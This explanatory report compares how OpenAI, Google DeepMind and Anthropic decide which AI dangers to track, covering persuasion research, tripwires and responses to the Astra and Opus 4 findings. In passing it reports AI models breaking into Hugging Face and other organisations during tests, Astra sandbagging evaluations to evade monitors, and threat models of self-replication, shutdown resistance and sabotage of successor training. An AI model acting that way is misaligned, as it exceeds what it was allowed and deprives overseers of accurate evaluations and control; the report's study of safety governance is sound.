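Similarly, the institute planned to have forecasters on opposite sides agree beforehand which short-term events would change their minds about extinction, and then watch for those events. The next large group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

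## Persuasion: dropped by one AI company, tracked by another

Before each release, an AI company has to decide which dangers to test the new model for, even if forecasters disagree, and it usually works from a short list. In December 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put persuasion on its list because a model that was very good at changing people's minds might help someone swing an election or extract secrets. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added almost the same danger to its own list and called it harmful manipulation.

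### How OpenAI sorts dangers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document, contains the rule that left persuasion out. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI applies five criteria to each capability, meaning something a model can do:

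1. Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model, an account of who or what could cause the harm and by which steps, ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could do the same thing with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that attacker's resources.
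5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no practical way to put it right.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI sets thresholds for it, tests for it before releasing any model that might cross one, and prepares the safeguards needed if a model does. A capability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm becomes a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without testing every release. The framework doesn't cover any other capabilities, although other company rules may.

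Tracking a risk therefore means monitoring it and setting a threshold that triggers action. Making it a Research Category is closer to developing better ways to monitor it. A company that leaves a risk out of its framework has dismissed it only if no other part of the company is monitoring it.

### Four dangers and three outcomes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and, as a single category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI described them as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The 2025 version rearranged them.

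OpenAI moved self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, out of the model autonomy category and into its own. It saw a sudden acceleration that people would struggle to follow as a plausible, new and potentially irremediable danger. It could also set measurable thresholds, such as a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

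OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks to those it researches. It argued that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the danger without classified information. The physical obstacles make the danger less plausible and the secrecy makes it hard to measure, but OpenAI did not suggest that the harm would be small.

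Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down, as when a system escapes from a data centre. It had also been part of model autonomy, which OpenAI had been tracking. In 2025 OpenAI made it a Research Category because it judged that the threat models were not mature enough for a Tracked Category but might become so.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It explained each of these changes in a paragraph but did not go through the criteria one by one. The table does, with a question mark wherever an answer is inferred rather than stated by OpenAI.

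| Criterion | Self-improvement | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous replication | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Less so, because of physical barriers | Threat model immature | Yes? |
| Measurable | Yes? | Not without secret information | Not yet | Partly? |
| Severe | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Only in extreme cases? |
| Net new | Yes | Unclear? | Yes? | Yes, because it is cheaper? |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Potentially | Yes? | Yes? | Mostly not? |
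| Outcome | Tracked | Research | Research | Outside |

### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

OpenAI's reason for the removal was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not name the criterion.

Persuasion seems to meet the first and fourth criteria. OpenAI itself described a causal path in 2023, when it wrote that a sufficiently persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. Propaganda is old, but the fourth criterion also counts harms that were previously too expensive. OpenAI pointed out that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation, and that a model could do this work at almost no cost.

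OpenAI had been measuring its models' persuasiveness, so it is hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured. In one test, it compared the models' arguments with those that people had posted on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. It rated o1, a 2024 model, as a medium risk for persuasion. These tests measure whether a reader finds an argument convincing, not whether it could lead to thousands of deaths, so a strict judge might still say that they don't "closely track" severe harm.

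Severity is a better candidate. OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage. If a party used chatbots to win an election it would otherwise have lost, the damage to democracy itself would not count. The Delphi survey described earlier did count such damage, which may help explain why its experts rated so many risks as possible catastrophes. But the definition can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because in 2023 the company used a similar one (hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people) and still tracked persuasion.

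The severity criterion also requires only one plausible threat model, and OpenAI had already sketched one. Its 2023 scale had four levels:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper |
| High | Like a person who can change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

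A model at the critical level could presumably talk a technician into sabotaging a power station, or a laboratory worker into handing over a virus, and the harm would be severe. A model at the medium level would be a nuisance. Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk therefore depends on which level the assessor has in mind. British officials face the same difficulty when they choose a worst-case scenario for the National Risk Register.

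Ordinary persuasion fails the last criterion most clearly, because opinions tend to change slowly, opponents can respond, and voters can remove a government at the next election. The exception is a government that wins by manipulation and then stops holding fair elections.

OpenAI's most substantial argument was that many of the problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It mentioned its work on a technical standard for showing where content comes from and its support for state laws on the subject. This argument is about who can prevent the harm, which none of the five criteria covers. In the earlier formula, it means that r, the share of the loss that the company's own safeguards would prevent, is small. That can be a good reason to spend money elsewhere, but OpenAI would have to apply it to every danger, including cyberattacks, where a criminal who is refused help can also try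 another company's model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion and that work on medium-level risks belongs elsewhere in the company. But no public campaign or labelling law would protect people from a model that could talk almost anyone into anything. Mowshowitz also put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models, which recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. The recommendation is sensible, though o3's answer is weak evidence.

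OpenAI's Research Categories include capabilities that cause no severe harm directly but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. The ability to persuade an engineer to switch off a model's monitoring would fit that description. The RAND team that studied how AI could cause human extinction likewise listed the ability to persuade people and avoid detection among the four capabilities an AI would need. In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. In 2025, OpenAI put deception under a Research Category called undermining safeguards and social engineering under one called long-range autonomy, but it no longer had a category that covered persuasion of the public.

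According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence campaigns. It therefore still looks for people who are already misusing its models, though it has dropped a test that could warn of the danger before a model's release.

### The trouble with "measurable"

OpenAI's rule is good by the standards of most companies. Anyone can read its list of criteria, apply them to a new danger and complain if OpenAI reaches a different answer. The list also makes it possible to ask which criterion persuasion fails.

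The criteria were less useful for the decision about persuasion. OpenAI published them on the same day it removed persuasion, so an outsider can't tell whether it dropped persuasion because it failed the criteria or wrote the criteria to exclude it. For dangers that come up later, the criteria will already be in place. OpenAI also gave no specific condition for reopening the question. It promised to review its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns something significant, which could mean almost anything.

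The five criteria also leave out probability, the cost of testing, and whether a warning would come in time, all of which matter for triage. "Plausible" requires a causal path but no estimate of its probability, so a 1 in 10 danger and a 1 in a million danger can both count as plausible.

The main objection is to the second criterion, that a danger be measurable. Whether it is measurable depends on whether somebody has built a good test for it, or could, and not on how large the danger is. The criterion can therefore exclude a scenario that could kill millions because nobody knows how to test for it, and keep a smaller one that is easy to test for. OpenAI's announcement shows this dependence on tests when it describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

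The criterion could also reward neglect, because a company that spends nothing on tests for a danger will have no good way to measure it and can then leave it untracked for that reason. Some dangers may also become harder to measure as models improve. One of OpenAI's Research Categories is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. A model that did this well would make every other test less reliable.

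OpenAI argues in its defence that tracking a danger achieves little without a test for it. A company can't raise an alarm at a threshold it can't detect, and tracking many untestable dangers would take specialists away from the ones they can assess. OpenAI uses its Research Categories to keep the untestable ones from being forgotten.

The strength of that defence depends on what the Research Categories require. OpenAI promised to develop threat models for them, work on better tests, and share summaries with the public where feasible. A group of senior staff periodically reviews the results and decides whether to recommend changes. Some of the categories also affect releases indirectly. For example, if a model reaches a high level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. If a model seems to be sandbagging, OpenAI must work around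 this or assume a cautiously high score.

But OpenAI did not commit to testing each model for the research dangers, setting thresholds for them, spending a set amount, or finishing by a set date. For autonomous replication, OpenAI lists its response as converting it to a Tracked Category, but does not say what finding would cause this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, particularly on dangers from models that act against their developers' wishes.

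The Research Categories had a hard test in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. By then, long-range autonomy had been a Research Category for fifteen months. OpenAI defines it as carrying out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. Promoting it to a tracked category might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity.

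A simple fix would be to give every Research Category a deadline. If there is no adequate test by then, the company would have to publish its best estimate of the danger and say what it will do without a test. The company would then have to put some effort into dangers that are hard to measure, which would give it a motive to learn how to measure them.

### What Google and the European Union decided

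Two other institutions considered manipulation soon after OpenAI dropped it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

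In September 2025 Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and could plausibly cause harm on a severe scale. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind tracks only severe dangers, but it concluded that manipulation could be one of them.

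OpenAI then had to address manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its obligations under the European code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The document covers the same four risks as the code, and its description of manipulation includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from a single incident. The older framework's financial threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times as high.

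OpenAI now has two lists of risks, its own in the Preparedness Framework and a legal one. Persuasion is only on the legal list. When it announced that list, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The legal list has changed OpenAI's practice less than one might expect. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of capability. It says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and it gives no tiers for that risk, although the European code calls for companies to define measurable ones for all four. OpenAI repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Listing a risk in law does not provide a way to test for it, and regulators will have to decide how long to accept assessments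 that are still "exploratory".

Under the document, OpenAI records its reasons for deciding that a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. This practice would improve the original framework, but OpenAI never published such a condition for its removal of persuasion.

### How persuasive AI models are

Experiments can help show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind judged the danger better. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Most of them talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinions about 9 points towards the model's side. The most persuasive combination of training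 and instructions moved them about 16 points, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The same study found that the most persuasive models filled their conversations with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. Using information about the person made little difference. But in an earlier experiment with 900 people, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent only when it knew details such as the other person's age and politics. With those details, it won 64% of the debates where the two weren't equally persuasive.

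*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with voters in three countries. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, some 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

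These effects are large for political persuasion, but they probably overstate the effect outside an experiment. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and most voters would end the chat. A 4-point shift on a scale is also far too small to change most people's votes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for the difficulty of reaching people. They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, a smaller effect than Lin and colleagues found. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but noted that ordinary methods were still much easier to scale.

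These results put the models somewhere above medium on OpenAI's old scale but well short of critical, since even the best combination left most people's opinions closer to where they started than to the opposite end of the opinion scale. No experiment has shown anything like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that training with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points.

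OpenAI was therefore probably right that persuasion had not reached its bar for severe harm. The experiments also show that persuasion is one of the easiest AI dangers to measure, because researchers can pay a few thousand people to talk to a new model and know within weeks whether it is more persuasive than the last one. Special training increased persuasiveness more than model size did, so persuasiveness could jump suddenly, and a company that doesn't test for it would find out late.

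Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that special training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time. A propagandist who can do that doesn't need OpenAI's latest product, so testing that product is a poor way to measure what propagandists can do. This finding is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that society has to solve the problem.

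An example with invented figures shows how much the decision depends on the share of the loss that safeguards would prevent. Suppose manipulation could cause a loss of $300bn and safeguards would cost $200m. Testing would cost $1m over the same period, with a 50% chance of giving a timely warning if the threat is real and a 1% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. If the company's safeguards would prevent a tenth of the loss, testing is better than dismissal when the probability that the threat is real is above about 1 in 5,000. If most manipulators would switch to another model, so that the safeguards prevented only a thousandth of the loss, that probability would have to be above about 1 in 17.

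Google DeepMind's decision looks better than OpenAI's unless the second case is close to the truth. That may be so for ordinary propaganda, which small models can already produce well enough, but it is unlikely for the critical level, which only the most advanced models could reach at first. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company should track dangers long before they become problems, and a cheap test for an extreme capability is a good way to do so. The European code also raises the share of the loss that safeguards can prevent, because it applies to many companies at once and leaves a manipulator fewer alternatives.

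### Anthropic's unexplained removals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its own list in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new ones. The third covers AI that could automate the work of large research teams. The fourth, high-stakes sabotage, was new. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, and so could secretly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For instance, an AI system that helps train its successor might tamper with the training or with the evidence about whether the successor is safe.

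In version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and the references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that Anthropic gave no explanation and suggested that it might now think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Cyber operations had only been a capability under "active assessment", not a full category. The nuclear change was more abrupt, because in March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

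OpenAI and Anthropic both moved nuclear weapons down their lists, but only OpenAI gave reasons. A reader who learnt that a model had designed a working nuclear component without classified data would know that OpenAI's case had weakened, but nobody can say what evidence would weaken Anthropic's. When the British government dropped Russian gas supplies from its risk register, it avoided this problem with a single sentence of explanation.

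Anthropic may still test for these dangers. It describes the policy as covering only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and handles other concerns through its usage rules, its research on effects on society and separate documents for regulators. Any work on manipulation seems to belong there too, since none of the four thresholds mentions it. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a danger that a company monitors privately from one it has dismissed.

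The removal of cyber operations soon looked awkward. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September OpenAI gave a model its highest cybersecurity danger rating for the first time. These events don't prove that Anthropic was wrong, because its policy is about threats to human existence or to the stability of the world, and the break-ins came nowhere near that. But events like these are a good reason to revisit a dismissal, and a written reason for the removal would have made it possible to check whether they mattered.

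None of the four later versions up to July 2026 restored the two dangers to the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, renamed the sabotage category "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept its definition. It also made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons more precise. A model now reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists whose help the team would otherwise need.

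Anthropic put secret sabotage by AI models on its main list of dangers without first having a reliable test for it. Sabotage would probably fail OpenAI's criteria, because a model capable of it might also hide that ability in a test, and the harm would come much later. OpenAI lists its closest equivalent, undermining safeguards, as a Research Category. Anthropic recommends that every developer use whatever evidence it has to make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in reports every three to six months.

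An argument about risk is harder to check than a test score. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Even so, critics can challenge a weak argument once it is public, but they have no argument to challenge when a company leaves a danger off its list because it has no test for it.

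### A framework under revision

OpenAI may change its criteria soon. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and intended to involve outside organisations. The announcement followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a model called Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The changes it described concern monitoring, security and how models behave during training, but not the choice of which dangers to track.

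On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the April 2025 framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement about safeguards from training to release. By early December it had apparently not issued a new framework, so persuasion was still outside the existing one.

The revision gives OpenAI a chance to state what would make it restore persuasion as a category, and it could base that condition on its 2023 levels. For example, OpenAI could pay for a yearly experiment that compares its best model with professional campaigners, and agree to restore the category if the model beat them by a margin fixed beforehand. The experiment would be better if it measured people's actions as well as their stated beliefs, such as whether they hand over a password or give away money, because the critical level was about getting people to act against their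 own interests.

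## Biology and cyber tripwires at Anthropic and OpenAI

If OpenAI promised to track persuasion again once a model outperformed professional campaigners, that promise would be a tripwire. A company that chooses the warning sign and the response in advance can put off a costly decision about a scenario without dismissing it.

Waiting to buy safeguards can save a lot of money. Suppose safeguards cost $100m a year, and a dangerous ability will appear at the start of one of the next five years, each equally likely. A company that buys the safeguards now pays $500m over five years. A company that waits for the ability to appear pays for three years on average, or $300m, plus perhaps $50m for tests. It saves an average of $150m, if the tests detect the ability in time and the company keeps its promise to buy the safeguards.

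Anthropic reached a tripwire for biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI reached one for cyberattacks in August 2026. Neither company knew at first whether its model had crossed the threshold.

### Karnofsky's criteria

By late 2024 several AI companies had published tripwires, but they had hardly explained how they chose them. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good one:

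1. The ability poses a plausible threat. If a company released the model widely without special safeguards, it would add to the dangers society already faces.
2. The safeguards are hard to put in place.
3. The possible damage is very large, with a real chance of more than $100bn or a substantial chance of more than $10bn.
4. The description of the ability is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
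5. The ability might appear fairly soon.

The second criterion follows from what a company loses by waiting. If a quick, cheap measure would remove most of a risk, a company should take it without a tripwire, as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Strong protection against model theft can take years to build, so a company has more reason to plan it in advance and delay the expense.

The third criterion takes into account how people would respond. An AI model that was very good at fraud might cause some early losses, but banks would then spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps with the same kind of AI, and the total damage might stay well below $10bn.

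For the fourth criterion, Karnofsky suggests describing a "limit eval", the hardest test of an ability that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task that is as hard as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real disaster, but no harder test would be practical, so the company should assume that the danger is real. If a model fails an easier test that it would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval, the company can stop worrying for now.

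Karnofsky also listed six possible tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The sixth concerns persuasion, measured for instance by how many votes a campaign changes per dollar. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework four months later. Karnofsky presented the list as a sketch and conceded that nobody had yet published a detailed analysis of how any of these dangers would unfold.

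### The parts of a tripwire

A working tripwire needs an indicator, a threshold, a safety margin below the threshold, a testing schedule, and a promised response. The table shows these parts for the two tripwires as they stood before the companies reached them.

| Part | Anthropic: biological and similar weapons | OpenAI: Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests on related tasks, and experts who try to get dangerous help | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies if needed |
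| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such a weapon | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| Safety margin | The model must be "sufficiently far below" the threshold | No fixed margin, but work on safeguards starts if a crossing looks likely |
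| Test schedule | Every six months | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Response | ASL-3 safeguards | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI applies the Critical label to abilities that are dangerous even during development, but it required a full set of tests only before release. Those tests could come months after the danger began.

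### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the models from opportunistic theft.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's move from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) to ASL-3. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare stricter safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model proved to need them.

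The evidence on that model, Claude Opus 4, was suggestive. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks Anthropic used as stand-ins for weapons work. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved much less, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

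None of this showed that Opus 4 could help an amateur make a weapon, and Anthropic said it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. But Anthropic explained that its policy also required the stricter safeguards for a model it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and exempted vetted users with legitimate work. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop criminals from stealing the model. Two people now had to approve access to the model's files, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems made the files slow to copy.

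On 14 May 2025, the same month it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic also amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could reliably stop a skilled employee with authorised access. Still, a company can keep a commitment more easily if it can change the terms when the commitment falls due.

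Anthropic kept open the option of removing the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It later judged that they had been feasible at reasonable cost, which made acting on weak evidence a good decision. Even if Opus 4 didn't need the safeguards, Anthropic expected to need them soon for another model.

### Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes several days of tests and expert assessments of a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI concluded from these on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

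OpenAI confirmed the crossing 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a public test, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tried the model on well-protected software, where it found serious, previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it released the model to the public.

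The table compares what OpenAI had promised in 2025 with what it did.

| Promise in the 2025 framework | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI announced a revision on 18 August and had apparently not published it by early December |
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules, continued smaller-scale training, and held its largest run until 28 August |
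| Release a Critical model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and released Astra on 3 September |

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. This drew the most attention, but it was apparently not a response to the tripwire. OpenAI dates the pause to the period after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July, a week before the finding about Astra, that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and applied only to the latest models OpenAI meant to release.

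OpenAI responded to the Astra finding by slowing development rather than halting it completely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until OpenAI had the right safeguards. By 18 August, some Astra training was running under the new rules, while a significant number of other tasks were still paused. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring of models as they run, at considerable cost.

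OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The halt applied only to models that had reached the threshold, and only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached the threshold. In that case the framework called for starting work on safeguards, which OpenAI did. By the time it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, it had written down that the safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model for attacks and stop the model from taking harmful actions of its own.

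But OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it made the promise, so in August it had four weeks to write the standard, meet it and judge whether it had succeeded, with a finished product ready to release. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Outsiders can't tell whether the release date influenced the standard.

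In tests of techniques for bypassing its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. About one request in twelve still got past this layer of safeguards, so OpenAI relied on further checks behind it and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The tripwire led to stronger protection and some delay, but not to the halt that a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected.

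### When a company can't rule out a danger

Both companies acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Under this standard, a company must act unless it has shown that the model is safe, so poor tests cost it money and it has a reason to improve them. If it had to act only after showing that the model was dangerous, it would benefit from poor tests, because it would not have to act on dangers it couldn't demonstrate.

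Suppose a company tests 100 models and 20 of them are dangerous (the numbers are invented). It could act only on strong evidence, or it could act whenever it can't rule out the danger, which would cause more false alarms.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on strong evidence | 10 | 2 |
| Act unless the company can rule out the danger | 1 | 32 |

The cautious rule catches nine more dangerous models and raises 30 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a dangerous model does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Anthropic's classifiers easily met this condition, since the harm from a single biological attack could far exceed the expense of running them for several years. The condition is harder to meet for a rule that stops a company's main research, although the possible damage may still be large enough.

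Only Anthropic's written policy applied the cautious rule to the full response. OpenAI used the words "cannot rule out", but under its framework they triggered only preparation, and OpenAI would decide later whether to halt, based on all the evidence.

The cautious rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but passing the tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Once every new model is in that zone, every one triggers the rule, so the rule can't show whether a model is more dangerous than the last.

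A limit eval is meant to settle such cases, and Anthropic supported something close to one, a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Nine months after introducing ASL-3, Anthropic still didn't know whether the precaution had been necessary.

OpenAI got an answer about Astra in less than a month because a cyber test can closely resemble a real attack. A model that finds an unknown flaw in well-protected software has demonstrated the ability being tested. In biology, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model, wait while they do the lab work, and then guess how well success at a harmless task predicts success at making a weapon. A biological tripwire therefore needs a wider safety margin, or a response the company can keep in place for years without an answer.

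### How a tripwire fires late

An alarm can also come too late. According to the British government figure cited earlier, the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months, so if an alarm came five months late, models could already complete tasks about twice as long.

If a company tests every six months, a model could cross the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out a model's full ability (for example, by not giving it good tools or several attempts), adds to the delay. If capability doubles every five months, a test that makes a model look half as capable as it is delays the alarm by five months. If the company then needs four months to build the safeguards, the delays add up to 15 months, or three doublings. In the worst case, the models would be eight times as capable as the threshold before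 the safeguards are ready. To avoid this, the company would have to set its alarm at an eighth of the dangerous level.

Anthropic reported such problems in a review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of others. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. Testing half as often may be worthwhile if the tests are better, but the longer interval calls for a wider margin. The original policy had mentioned a sixfold margin in the scale of training. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

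OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw that ability out. This is sensible, but a lower bound can't rule out a risk unless the company also estimates how far the model's true ability might exceed it.

Testing is harder still if a model behaves differently during tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. The evidence for such evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was pushed to evade, and in other tests it stayed within its limits better than its predecessor. But if a company can't detect deliberate underperformance, more tests of the same kind won't help, because the model could underperform in all of them.

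### The reward for not declaring a crossing

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work for the company that would pay for the response. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100bn of damage, and a pause that costs the company $5bn would prevent it. The pause prevents $10bn of expected damage, so the company should declare that the model has crossed the threshold. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear only 2% of the damage, its own expected loss is $200m, and it would save money by finding a reason not to declare.

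If the response cost $100m instead, the same company would gain by declaring. This may be part of why Anthropic acted on such weak evidence in 2025, when the safeguards were affordable. It also exposes a weakness in Karnofsky's second criterion, because tripwires are meant for dangers whose safeguards are hard and expensive, and a company has most to gain by not declaring in those cases.

OpenAI's vaguely worded Critical threshold covers flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected systems, and nobody has said how many that is. After the Hugging Face break-in, several critics, including the head of the watchdog Midas Project and a lawyer at Encode AI, argued that the models involved had already crossed the threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The Midas Project's founder conceded that the wording left room for dispute,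 since the flaws in that case might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether the models had crossed the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

The same critics had already said in February 2026 that OpenAI released a model with High cyber ability, the level below Critical, without the required protections against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown that it could. Both readings of the framework are possible, and OpenAI chose the one that required fewer protections.

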